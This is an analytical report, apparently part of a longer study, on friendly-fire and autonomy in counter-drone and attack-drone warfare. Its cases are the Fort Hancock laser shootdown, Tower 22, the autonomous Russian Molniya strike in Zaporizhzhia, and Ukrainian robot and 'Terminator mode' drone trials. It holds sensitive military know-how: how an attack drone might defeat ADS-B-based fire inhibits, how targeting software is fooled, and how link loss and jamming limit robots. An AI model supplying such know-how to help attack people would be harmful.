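No public account describes the shot step by step, but the manufacturer's description and a later test show how the operator and the software divide the work. AeroVironment's *LOCUST Directed Energy Counter-UAS System* (2026), a data sheet, says that outside sensors can point the system towards an object, which its software then tracks automatically. The operator watches high-definition video to judge whether the object is a threat, and works the weapon with an ordinary game controller. The Huntsville Business Journal (2026) reports that in a newer model, the operator locks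 on to a drone and AI keeps tracking it as it approaches. Automatic tracking matters because the laser beam has to stay on the same part of a moving drone long enough to burn it.

A person fires the Army's laser. Colonel Scott McLellan, deputy director of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said that "you almost have to force it to fire" (DefenseScoop, *Inside a 'first of its kind' counter-drone laser test*, 2026). Nothing in these sources suggests that the laser chose its own target, so it had a human in the loop and was not an autonomous weapon.

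The mistake at Fort Hancock was therefore at least partly human. AeroVironment advertises AI that helps with "identifying" targets as well as tracking them, but nobody has said whether the screen labelled the CBP drone as hostile or merely drew a box around it, so the software's role is unknown. It is also unknown how long the soldiers had to decide, though there would usually be time to make a phone call if a drone was only watching the border.

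Laser Wars' *The Xboxification of Laser Weapons* argues that people may be too slow to operate anti-drone lasers, since an operator has to confirm the target by eye, turn the weapon towards it, refine the aim and fire. That may be true against a swarm of attack drones, but at Fort Hancock a faster system with the same information would have destroyed the same friendly drone sooner.

### Why small drones are hard to tell apart

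Most small drones lack IFF equipment because it adds weight, cost and power consumption. It would also put secret codes aboard a machine that often crashes where the enemy can pick it up.

A drone's appearance doesn't help much in identifying who is flying it. Cartels mostly fly crudely adapted off-the-shelf drones, according to Stone (2026), in *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*. Police forces and armies buy off-the-shelf drones too, so the same model may belong to either side. Behaviour is just as ambiguous, because smugglers and CBP both hover drones near the border to watch each other.

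That leaves flight plans, which each agency keeps to itself unless it has a reason to share them. A soldier who doesn't know about a friendly flight has to guess based on which drones usually appear in the area. Officials told Congress that more than 27,000 drones came within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, or about 150 a day. Suppose 147 of those 150 are smugglers' drones and three are CBP drones the soldier hasn't been told about. A soldier who assumes every unknown drone is hostile will be right 98% of the time, but will shoot at all three CBP drones.

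Most alarms on the border are correct, unlike those in the quiet city district, where most are false. A border crew can have an excellent record and still endanger its own side, because its errors all affect the few friendly aircraft.

### The opposite error: Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 an attack drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The next day two US officials said the defenders might have mistaken it for an American drone returning to the base, and so not tried to shoot it down. Baldor and Madhani (2024) reported this as a preliminary account in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*.

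The account changed about a week later. According to the drone news site UAS Vision, the military's initial assessment was that the defenders had probably not detected the drone, perhaps because it flew low.

The Army's full investigation reached a third conclusion, blaming the night crew's "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". The Washington Post (2025) obtained the report of more than 4,500 pages, although the Army withheld over half of them. At 5.30 a.m. the crew was watching an American drone finish its flight. A minute later the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The crew kept watching the American drone as it landed, with the base's surveillance camera also trained on it, and nobody assessed the unknown object as a threat. About four minutes later the object exploded in the living quarters.

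So the friendly drone seems to have distracted the crew rather than led them to misidentify the enemy, though even this is not entirely settled. Crew members told investigators that they never saw the drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too distant to matter. The radars could not classify objects as drones, and the crew was exhausted from 12-hour shifts. Commanders had turned down the base's requests for a better radar and for a weapon that could shoot drones down. The base had only electronic systems to disable drones or push them off course.

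### Trading one error for the other

The soldiers at Fort Hancock fired on a friendly drone, which is the opposite of the error at Tower 22, where the crew let an enemy drone in. A commander can always make one of these errors rarer by accepting more of the other, and how far to go depends on how much harm each would do.

Let *p* be the probability that an unknown drone is hostile, *F* the cost of shooting down a friend and *E* the cost of letting an enemy through. On average, firing costs (1 − *p*)*F* and holding fire costs *pE*. Firing is the better choice when:

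*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *E*)

With invented costs, where 1 is the loss of one small friendly drone, the threshold moves a great deal:

| Possible enemy | Possible friend | *F* | *E* | Fire if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler's drone watching a patrol | Small drone | 1 | 0.25 | 80% |
| Attack drone heading for a barracks | Small drone | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Attack drone heading for a barracks | Aircraft with people aboard | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

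An army at war might therefore reasonably shoot at almost every unidentified small drone near its barracks and accept losing many of its own drones. Doing the same would be disastrous where the unidentified object could be a helicopter. Both drones and helicopters fly over a city under attack, so a single rule on when to shoot works badly across the whole airspace.

The border soldier in the earlier example is 98% sure, well above the 80% threshold. Firing would be sensible on that evidence, but it would still sometimes destroy a CBP drone. Giving the soldier CBP's flight plan would do much more to prevent this than telling the soldier to be more careful.

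A false alarm does much less harm than a mistaken shot, and the crew at Tower 22 did not need to know whose drone it was to tell everyone to take cover. If the object had turned out to be a bird, the alarm would have disturbed some people's sleep. It was therefore worth sounding even if the probability of attack was very low, and more so because intelligence had warned of an attack some 90 minutes earlier. Repeated false alarms are harmful, though, because people stop running for the bunker.

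### Ways to mark a friend

Moving the threshold only exchanges one error for another. Reducing both requires better information about who is flying.

One approach is for friendly aircraft to broadcast their identity. Commercial planes do this with a radio signal called Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B), which also gives their position. On 7 and 8 March 2026 the Pentagon, the FAA and other agencies tested the Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Testers flew aircraft behind simulated enemy drones, and the laser blocked its operator from firing when it detected ADS-B. At one point it shut down unexpectedly while tracking a target. It had picked up an aircraft approaching Albuquerque, far out of the laser's reach but within one degree of its line of aim.

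The testers also fired for up to eight seconds at the fuselage of a Boeing 767 and reported no structural damage. That result was for the laser's maximum effective range, where the beam is weakest. McLellan said they fired from other distances too, but the test documents are not public. In April the FAA (2026) announced that such lasers "do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft".

This safeguard works for airliners but not for a small drone that sends no such signal. It also depends on the equipment being switched on. In January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington, killing 67 people, and the House Oversight Committee (2025) lists the helicopter's switched-off ADS-B among the missteps that led to the crash.

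In a war, an enemy can receive the broadcast as easily as a friend can, and use it to find the drone. An enemy could also copy it. If a laser will not fire near anything that transmits like an airliner, an attack drone might get through by carrying a cheap transmitter or by following a busy flight path. Encrypted IFF is harder to imitate, but an enemy can still detect its radio replies.

Every agency could put its drones on one shared map of the air. That would have prevented the Fort Hancock shootdown if CBP had entered its flight. But the map would depend on radio links, which enemies jam, and anyone who broke into it would see every friendly drone. Errors would also spread to everyone using the map, as they did in 2003 among Patriot batteries that shared reports with each other.

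Reserved corridors and times need less equipment. After the Fort Hancock shootdown, the FAA barred most pilots from the area until 24 June. Emergency flights could still enter if they first called the civilian control centre in Albuquerque, which would coordinate with the military. Calling ahead is workable for an occasional rescue helicopter, but would be much less so for hundreds of small drones that different units launch at a few minutes' notice. Predictable flights also help the enemy. The Tower 22 investigators thought the attackers might have expected the American drone's landing and timed their strike for it.

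The simplest remedy is to require operators to notify each other before flying or firing. Federal law already requires agencies to coordinate counter-drone action with the FAA, but that protects aircraft the FAA knows about. At Fort Hancock, the drone's pilot needed to notify the people operating the laser. Opromolla (2026), in *Joint Task Force-Southern Border, CBP conduct counter-drone training*, reported that soldiers and CBP officers held joint counter-drone training at Fort Bliss on 9 April. On a quiet border, a phone call before each launch would probably prevent most such accidents, but at the front a drone may reach the neighbouring unit before the warning does.

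### Inquiries, and eleven more drones

On 13 March, Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of the Defense, Transportation and Homeland Security departments to investigate both incidents together. She wanted them to examine who decided what, whether officials had obeyed the law and what danger civilian aircraft had been in. No findings from a joint investigation appear to be public. At the classified briefing on 4 March, according to Cantwell's letter, the agencies' leaders had already admitted to serious failures.

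The Pentagon's inspector general is working on a related problem. Its *Reannouncement of the Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (June 2026) describes a study of how poorly the department's counter-drone systems work together and how to standardise them. "DoW" stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The announcement does not mention Texas.

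The military kept using the laser, and overnight on 25–26 August it destroyed three drones in the Rio Grande Valley, in southern Texas. The task force judged them hostile because they were supporting activities that physically threatened soldiers and CBP officers, according to DVIDS's *Joint Task Force* (2026), a military press release. Mexico's defence ministry described them as commercial-style drones that migrant smugglers used to watch the authorities, according to Texas Public Radio's *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border*. The two descriptions may well fit the same drones, and neither government suggested that they were friendly.

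By 7 September the count had reached 11. Military officials said that drone activity in the valley had fallen by about 75% and that they now coordinated regularly with the FAA, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* (2026). The fall is plausible, since smugglers want to avoid losing drones, but the figure covers less than two weeks, and some pilots may have moved elsewhere along the border.

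Nobody has reported another friendly loss among the 11. The task force judges whether a drone is hostile by what it is being used for, and soldiers can often tell by watching it for a while. They have time to wait because, as Texas Public Radio notes, cartels have not been known to use armed drones inside the United States. Defenders of a city under attack would have to decide whether a drone was hostile before it arrived.

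## A drone that chose its own target in a city: Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a Russian attack drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a large Ukrainian city about 30 kilometres from the front. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Ukrainian investigators believe nobody was steering the drone. People had chosen the petrol station, and onboard software was supposed to choose what to hit there, probably the propane tanks.

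In Iraq and Texas, somebody was at least in a position to hold fire. If the investigators are right, nobody was in Zaporizhzhia.

### The strike

The regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, said on the day of the attack that a drone had struck the grounds of the station and damaged cars there, according to Glavcom's *Російський дрон вдарив по АЗС у Запоріжжі*. He reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three. The drone's autonomy became international news only seven weeks later, when the New York Times published an investigation on 24 August.

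The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft made of plywood and simple parts, with a stated range of up to 40 kilometres. A pilot normally steers it by radio. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes a newer version that carries only a camera and a computer, which navigate, search for a target and control the final dive.

Russia had used another drone with self-targeting software, the V2U, in combat since February 2025, and began AI-guided flights of the Molniya in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, then reported that a Molniya without a control antenna had hit a Ukrainian facility. On 3 July, three days before the deaths at the petrol station, he warned that Russian forces had begun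 using the autonomous version in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia, Levytska (2026) reports in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*.

### What the investigators found

Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone experts and a forensic team examined the wreckage. The most complete summary of what they told the Times is *NYT* (2026), an article by Meduza, an independent Russian news site.

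The Molniya drones that struck the city had no antenna for a pilot's radio link. About six of them flew in the group that included the fatal one, and Ukrainian officials said none was transmitting. This makes radio control by a pilot very unlikely, but it doesn't show that software picked a target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone with no antenna could also be following a programmed route. Control through an optical fibre would also explain the lack of transmissions, though Beskrestnov said in July that Russia was still testing a fibre-optic Molniya.

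Investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia, inside the recovered drones. It costs a few hundred dollars, and students and start-ups use it for robotics. In July, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* cautioned that no independent laboratory had confirmed which chip the Molniya carried. Nvidia has since recognised its product in the Times's photographs, which removes most of that doubt. But a computer that can recognise propane tanks may also be doing something else, such as working out the drone's position by comparing the ground below with stored pictures.

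The files on the computer are better evidence because they include a list of target types, which a drone that only flies to a fixed point would not need. The files were not encrypted, so the Ukrainians could read the code listing the kinds of object, including propane tanks, that developers had trained the software to recognise and attack. They could also see the terrain images that kept the drone on course.

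The Times reported what Ukrainian experts said about that code, so the public has to take its contents on trust. An outside laboratory could check the files, but apparently none has published a result. Ukrainian officials have an interest in drawing attention to Russian weapons and the Western parts inside them, but that is hardly a reason to think they invented the files.

It is also unclear how much of the evidence comes from the drone that killed the three people. Tom's Hardware writes that investigators recovered unencrypted modules from this attack as well as from intact test drones. The Insider, another Russian news site, mentions computers in the wreckage of other drones. Times reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode and photographed the computer inside each, but Meduza notes that the article shows no wreckage from the fatal one. It is reasonable to infer that the fatal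 drone probably ran the same software as the others in its group.

Even a perfect copy of the code would show only what the drone could do. There is no public flight record to show what happened in its last seconds. The drone hit the wall before reaching the station, so its software may not yet have recognised anything. Rzeczpospolita describes it dropping steeply towards the station, which fits a final attack on a chosen object, but a programmed route can also end in a dive.

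The evidence is strong that no pilot was steering by radio, fairly strong that this type of drone could choose its own targets, and weaker that this particular drone had already chosen one. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. In Rzeczpospolita's version, she says this holds only if the findings are confirmed. Some later headlines dropped both "Russian" and the condition.

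How autonomous the drone was also depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, people selected it and the software picked the point to aim at, which makes the drone semi-autonomous in the Department of Defense's terms; if it was a propane tank, the software selected it. "Fully autonomous" therefore slightly overstates the autonomy of a drone that people had sent to a specific address. The distinction made little difference to anyone standing there, because nobody was looking at the scene before the drone dived.

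### Recognition, navigation and the choice of a petrol station

Nothing published about 6 July suggests that the AI drone mistook the civilians it killed for something else. Its software was searching for objects like propane tanks, there were presumably some at the station, and the drone was heading towards them.

Recognition errors are still likely in a city, which has many objects that resemble a propane tank, such as water tanks, boilers and tanker lorries. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, judged that the developers had trained the software in virtual reality. Developers can easily produce huge numbers of simulated pictures, but these may leave out real conditions, such as a propane tank half hidden behind a van or shaded by a canopy.

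Sending the drone to a chosen station greatly reduces this problem. Suppose the software wrongly matches one harmless object in 1,000. If the drone searches all the way across the city and its camera passes over 2,000 such objects, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. If it starts searching only near the station and sees 50, the chance is about 5%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much an autonomous weapon's apparent accuracy can depend on where people choose to start its search.

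Accuracy of this kind does not protect bystanders. A program could identify propane tanks without error and still not detect a child next to one, unless its developers had also trained it to recognise people and turn away from them. The published accounts mention only objects to attack. *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, an article from the Slovenian outlet 24ur, notes that such software reacts to the pattern it has learned regardless of who is nearby.

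The visible failure was in the flight path. A fixed-wing drone can't stop and hover when it meets a building, and it needs a clear line down to its target. If it descends at an angle θ, a building of height *h* shields everything behind it up to a distance of *h* ÷ tan θ. At 20 degrees, a 15-metre building shields about 41 metres, and a 27-metre building about 74 metres. (These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published the real angle or height.) A line of descent that works over a field may therefore run into a building in a city. Ordinary overhead images show a roof's outline but not its height, and the published accounts don't mention whether the drone had any height data.

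The drone hit the wall because of a malfunction, but its users intended it to explode among propane tanks at a petrol station in a city in the afternoon. UNN's *Two people killed and three injured in an airstrike in Zaporizhzhia region* reported that in June a drone set fire to the liquefied gas tanks of a station in Zaporizhzhia and injured an employee. TSN's *Росія вдарила по Запоріжжю дронами* reported that on 9 July another drone burned down a station in the city, killing one person and injuring three. Neither account describes how the drone navigated. Both drones reached their stations but killed fewer people than the one that missed, probably by luck. A better flight path on 6 July might have saved the three people by the wall but killed others at the pumps.

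People made the decision to attack petrol stations in the first place. 24 Kanal's *Ворог атакував Запоріжжя* lists strikes on stations in Sumy, Izium and Kharkiv between 4 and 6 July, as well as others in Zaporizhzhia. The attack in Izium killed a 19-year-old attendant and, by preliminary accounts, came from rocket artillery, which cannot recognise targets. Russian forces were evidently attacking petrol stations with whatever weapons they had, including the autonomous Molniya. Whether a petrol station can be a lawful target depends on the written rules, but better software would not have corrected the decision to attack them.

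### Would a pilot have spared them?

Colonel Markus Reisner of the Austrian army, quoted in the 24ur article, argues for a human pilot because a pilot may hesitate, even from far away, or change their mind at the last moment. He doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy.

A pilot would probably have noticed the apartment building, but that might not have saved anyone. A competent pilot with orders to hit the propane tanks would have steered around the building and hit them. To prevent deaths, the pilot would have had to spot people in a small, shaky picture while the radio link was still working, and then be willing to abandon the attack.

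There is little reason to count on that willingness. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian drone operators in the Kherson region had deliberately attacked civilians they could see on their screens. TSN reports that Russia has since moved a unit from attacking the Kherson region to the Zaporizhzhia front. On 29 June, a week before the petrol station strike, a drone hit a minibus in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, according to Hromadske's *Russia attacks minibus in Zaporizhzhia, killing three, injuring at least seven* (2026). How that drone was guided isn't known, so the strike can't settle the argument.

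United Nations monitors counted at least 293 civilians killed by Russian strikes in June 2026, according to ZMINA's *Russian strike on petrol station in Ukraine’s Dnipropetrovsk Oblast kills three* (2026). The Insider notes that before 6 July nobody had reported deaths from Russian drones that choose their own targets. People therefore presumably chose the targets in nearly all of those 293 cases.

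Reisner's point still holds, but in a weaker form. Some pilots do turn away, and using a drone without a pilot removes even that small chance. It also removes the chance that a pilot will refuse an order, or that a commander watching the video will call off the attack.

A piloted Molniya might have killed fewer people because its pilot would have needed a radio link, which defenders can detect and jam. Residents and soldiers in Ukraine carry detectors that pick up the signals of approaching drones. A drone that transmits nothing gives them no such warning, and Beskrestnov wrote when announcing the new Molniya that a detector "no longer saves you". Not all piloted drones have this weakness, since those controlled through a fibre-optic cable don't need a radio link.

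### Nets, sheeting and interceptors

Zaporizhzhia has had to find defences that don't rely on disrupting a radio signal. Tom's Hardware reports about 240 miles (nearly 390 kilometres) of anti-drone netting there. Netting is a sensible choice for a city that can't tell whether a person or a computer is steering an incoming drone, because it catches both kinds.

By 9 July, police, the National Guard and crews flying small interceptor drones had brought down an autonomous Molniya over Zaporizhzhia, the first confirmed success against that version. Euromaidan Press adds that the two interceptor models they used had accounted for 43% of the Molniyas Ukraine brought down in March. Most of those were presumably piloted, and the new version may be harder to catch. Beskrestnov said it shows up poorly on radar and gives off little heat, so defenders may not notice it until it is almost overhead. It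 also contains a charge that destroys it if somebody opens the top cover, which makes each intact wreck more valuable and more dangerous to examine.

One defence is plastic sheeting, which workers and residents have propped at odd angles around propane tanks so that the software won't recognise their shape. This would hardly fool a human pilot who knew the station, because it is still obviously a petrol station. But the software learned what a tank looks like from pictures, and it may not recognise one that looks different enough.

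No public results show whether the sheeting works, but its use suggests a limit to reliability claims. A manufacturer might correctly report that its software found 95% of the tanks in a test, but that figure applies only to tanks that looked like those in the test. City residents can change how things look overnight, and they have good reason to. Attackers can then retrain the software on pictures of tanks behind sheeting, which would leave the original figure of little use to either side.

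The public accounts also don't cover what the drone does if it finds nothing to attack. It might fly on until the battery runs out, dive at a stored position, or attack an object that matches its target less well. In each case, explosives come down somewhere in a city. Sheeting could therefore save the propane tanks but move the explosion to the next street. It would probably still be worth putting up, because burning propane would add to the damage.

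Dummy targets, which Maksym Savanevskyi discusses in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), are meant to make the software accept a false object, whereas sheeting is meant to make it miss a real one. On a battlefield a dummy can stand in an empty field, but a crowded city has few places where an explosion would hurt nobody. A geofence, which the Swedish demonstration tested, could keep a weapon out of a district, but it can't make the software better at judging what is inside the permitted area.

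### Ukraine's own trials

Ukraine has tested the same kind of autonomy, apparently earlier. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a 2024 test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which software searched an area and attacked what it found, according to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*.

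This was a much broader form of autonomy than the one in Zaporizhzhia, because nobody had picked a building or a vehicle. Nobody had a connection to the drones or video from them. Kokhanovskyy summed up the design as "Everything it sees will be killed" (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, 2026).

The evidence for the deaths is thin. Piloted drones that Ukrainian forces later sent over the area found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The people who ran the test concluded that the quadcopters had killed the soldiers and destroyed the truck. They may well have been right, but no published account mentions a survey of the same ground just before the test, so it's hard to know whether the bodies were already there. This was one of the most fought-over parts of the front, where artillery and ordinary drones were killing soldiers all the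 time.

Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but wasn't present, and Watson's *Ukraine*, an article from a Swiss news site, notes that nobody can independently check the story. The Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny. Without those records, a success is also hard to prove. If two drones killed one soldier each and a third hit the truck, the other seven of the ten are unaccounted for. They might have crashed in a field, hit the same truck again, or hit somebody the piloted drones didn't see.

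Some of those people could have been Ukrainian. Watson doubts that the software could tell friend from foe, and soldiers on foot carry no IFF equipment. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency that relayed a report by Ars Technica, also mentions the risk of friendly fire and attacks on civilians. Because the rule was to attack everything, safety depended on the area containing only enemies for as long as the drones were in the air. A scout who came back by an unplanned route, a resident who had refused to leave, or a Russian soldier trying to surrender would have been a target.

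It also depended on the drones being in the right place when they switched over. The published accounts don't explain what triggered the switch. If it was a timer, and the drones were drifting because jamming had cut off satellite navigation, a headwind of only two metres a second would have left them 1.2 kilometres short of the target area after ten minutes. On a flight from their own side's lines, that would put them closer to friendly troops. A switch based on position would avoid this, as long as the drone knew its position.

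Kokhanovskyy says the project stopped because of existing restrictions. Defence-industry sources told New Scientist that Ukraine bans AI from making the final attack on people, although the country had reportedly used drones that found and attacked vehicles by themselves as early as 2023. One academic told the magazine that the test must have shown that keeping humans in the loop works better militarily. That could be true, but the end of the project is weak evidence for it because there was a rule against continuing. UNIAN notes that nobody has said how well the quadcopters chose and hit targets compared with human pilots.

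More recent trials have been closer to the Russian approach of looking for objects. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister (not the governor of Zaporizhzhia), told the Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. Fuel tanks are therefore on both sides' target lists, and the software has to recognise much the same thing in a depot as at a petrol station. The danger to civilians depends far more on which of the two people send it to.

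The ban on autonomous attacks against people may not last. At the event where Kokhanovskyy described the test, other officials indicated that the government was already talking to defence companies about loosening it.

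## Robots against drones: the reported assault near Lyman, October 2026

In late October 2026, according to Russian military channels, 28 armed Ukrainian robots advanced without infantry near Lyman, a town in the Donetsk region, and Russian drones stopped them. Ukraine's ground robots still depend almost entirely on human operators, and people probably made nearly all the decisions on both sides.

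### What the Russian channels reported

A pro-Russian blogger circulated footage of the clash on 1 November, and a Russian military channel added a description of the robots four days later, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026). The channel attributed the robots to Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps. Eighteen carried two disposable anti-tank grenade launchers each, for 36 shots in total. Two more had belt-fed automatic grenade launchers, and the other eight carried explosives that would also destroy the robot when detonated. As of 6 November, the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack.

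The date and place are uncertain. A Ukrainian website that relied on Russian material dated the clash to 28 October. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) put it on or shortly before 30 October, near a village in the neighbouring Kharkiv region. The blogger named Russia's 3rd Motorised Rifle Division as the defender, whereas 24 Kanal named the 144th. The discrepancy matters because the Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of independent analysts, used the division's name to link the footage to the Lyman area.

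Axe calls it the largest confirmed attack of its kind, but "confirmed" seems too strong when the evidence is a Russian video montage. Defenders have a motive to exaggerate the size of an attack they beat, and an edited film of drone hits leaves out the misses. Axe notes that it isn't clear from the video whether any robot got close enough to attack. The make-up of the force is believable, though, because in September the corps itself described robots with paired grenade launchers, whose operators fired at Russian positions and then detonated the robots inside those positions. We can infer little from Ukraine's silence, since its army publicises its successes and has no reason to announce a failure.

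El Balad's *أوكرانيا تهاجم الخطوط الروسية بـ28 روبوتا أرضيا في أكبر اشتباك موثق* reports that Russian sources also said the robots had no air cover. If so, the outcome isn't surprising. The corps had used jammers to hold back Russian drones during its earlier offensive in the same area.

### Why this was not a flash war

In May, Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, said a "robot-against-robot engagement" was "a matter of time", according to RUSI's *Ukraine calls in 25,000 robots to be front-line 'cavalry'* (2026). The clash near Lyman may well have been one, in that machines destroyed machines. But ground robots are still mostly operated remotely, as RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out, and so are most FPV drones.

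Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, writes that each additional drone generally needs another operator, so the attack may have needed around 28 operators. She also cites a robot manufacturer's estimate that no more than 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Nobody has published how either side controlled its machines near Lyman. Some of the Russian drones may have had software that locked on to a robot for the last stretch of flight, but a pilot would normally still have chosen the robot.

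A flash war would require each side's software to respond to the other's without waiting for a person, and neither side had handed the decisions to software. Ground robots are also slow. At 7 to 15 kilometres an hour, they would need between 12 and 26 minutes to cross three kilometres (an assumed distance), which gave Russian commanders time to assess the situation and send drones, and Ukrainian commanders time to call off the attack. The clash is therefore not evidence for or against the idea that automated systems escalate fights. It also took place in a full-scale war, where one more assault crosses no obvious threshold.

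Robots could still lead to more fighting by making attacks easier to order. Axe puts the price of some models at a few tens of thousands of dollars. At an assumed $30,000 each, losing all 28 would cost $840,000 and no Ukrainians would die, so a commander might well try again the following week. People would then be escalating the fight, and they would have time to think about it. But many robot attacks presumably replace infantry attacks that would have happened anyway.

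### Two houses north of Dobropillia

Most of Ukraine's ground robots carry supplies or wounded soldiers. The defence ministry counted 7,511 robot missions in January 2026 and 16,676 in June, according to Gwara Media (2026). Bidochko gives a total of more than 100,000 by 20 August, while Defence24 cites ministry data showing nearly 168,000 logistics missions by 19 October. The difference between those totals would mean about 34,000 missions a month, twice the June rate, so they probably cover different things. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which belongs to the corps that reportedly attacked near Lyman, only 2% of robot missions are combat missions. If the same were true of the whole army, its robots would have carried out about 330 combat missions in June.

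The Ukrainian military made one such mission public in July. It is better documented than the Lyman assault and took place among buildings. Five Russian soldiers had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and hidden in a few small buildings north of Dobropillia, in the Donetsk region. Noone (2026) reports in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* that Ukrainian operators killed them with two ground robots and three aerial drones.

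In Kramarenko's *The Ukrainian military has shown ground robots armed with machine guns*, a battalion commander said the Ukrainians already had intelligence about the position. Quadcopters watched from above and helped direct the fire. According to RazomUA's *Instead of an assault group — a robot*, the ground robots moved in first and opened fire with heavy machine guns, which can hit targets up to a kilometre away. Their operators stayed under cover and aimed by hand or with software assistance. A heavy bomber drone and an FPV drone then attacked the position, but Censor.NET's *Pair of UGVs equipped with Browning M2 machine guns* describes the ground and air attacks as simultaneous. When one soldier ran for a neighbouring building, the bomber hit him there.

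The machines made up for each other's weaknesses. A soldier in a basement or a ruined building is hard to find or kill from the air, as the Center for European Policy Analysis notes. A ground robot can fire in through a window, but its camera is too low to show its operator who is leaving by the back door, which the quadcopter's operator can see. In the published accounts, software helped with aiming, and nothing suggests that it chose whom to attack.

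Nearly all of this comes from the regiment that carried out the attack, which also released the video. It said all five Russians died and both robots came back undamaged. None of the accounts mentions whether any residents were still there. A heavy machine-gun bullet can pass through an ordinary house wall, so an operator may hit someone in the next room whom no camera could see.

Surprise also helped. The Ukrainians intercepted radio messages in which the Russians reported machine-gun fire without realising that it came from robots. Near Lyman, by contrast, Russian reconnaissance reportedly spotted the robots on their way.

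### How robots lose their operators

A remotely operated robot needs an unbroken two-way link to carry commands out and video back. Bidochko writes that many early models had a control range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through ground that enemy drones watch. A 20-kilometre trip takes 80 minutes at 15 kilometres an hour and almost three hours at 7 kilometres an hour, the top speed of the robots used near Dobropillia.

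Suppose a robot permanently loses its link once in every ten hours of driving, on average. The chance of losing it during a trip of *t* hours is then 1 − *e*^(−*t*/10), or about one in eight for the faster robot and one in four for the slower one. In a group of 28, that would strand three or four of the faster robots, or seven of the slower ones, before the enemy had hit any, and the stranded robots would be easy targets. The failure rate is invented, but long, slow trips clearly need very reliable links.

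Buildings make the problem worse because a ground robot's antenna is so low. If an operator's antenna stands on a ten-metre mast two kilometres from a nine-metre house, the line of sight over the roof doesn't reach flat ground for another 18 kilometres. With a relay on a drone 200 metres above the same spot, the house hides only about 94 metres of ground behind it. Radio waves bend and reflect a little, so some signal still reaches the blocked area, but the difference explains why units use flying relays. The enemy can also shoot down or jam these relays.

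Satellite links avoid most of these obstacles. According to Noone, SpaceX's Starlink service makes operations like the one near Dobropillia possible because it keeps robots connected for longer than ordinary radio and is harder to jam. But Russia has fielded jammers since mid-2026 that flood the frequencies Starlink terminals use, according to Bidochko, and even without jamming the service often can't carry continuous video from a combat robot. The army also depends on a private company, which can limit its data. Terminals need a clear view of the sky, which they don't have in narrow streets or inside buildings.

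Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic models, which jamming doesn't affect, now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The fibre works less well for ground robots, because it catches on trees and stones and a blast can cut it.

Crews therefore fit several links to each robot. A second link, like a second sensor, helps much less if it fails for the same reasons as the first. For example, a robot that drives into a cellar may lose both its radio and satellite links.

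### Jamming one's own drones

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that drones use. The noise drowns out the signal for every receiver in range on those frequencies, whichever side it belongs to. A unit can leave some frequencies clear for its own machines, but enemy drones using those frequencies will get through as well.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for losses to friendly jamming in 2025 or 2026. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian drones, earlier estimated that Russia's own jammers disabled about half of its drones, according to Ukrainian News' *Every second russian drone falls due to action of "friendly" EW systems*. He blamed poor coordination between pilots and jammer crews. The share may well be lower now, if only because more drones are controlled through fibre-optic cable rather than radio.

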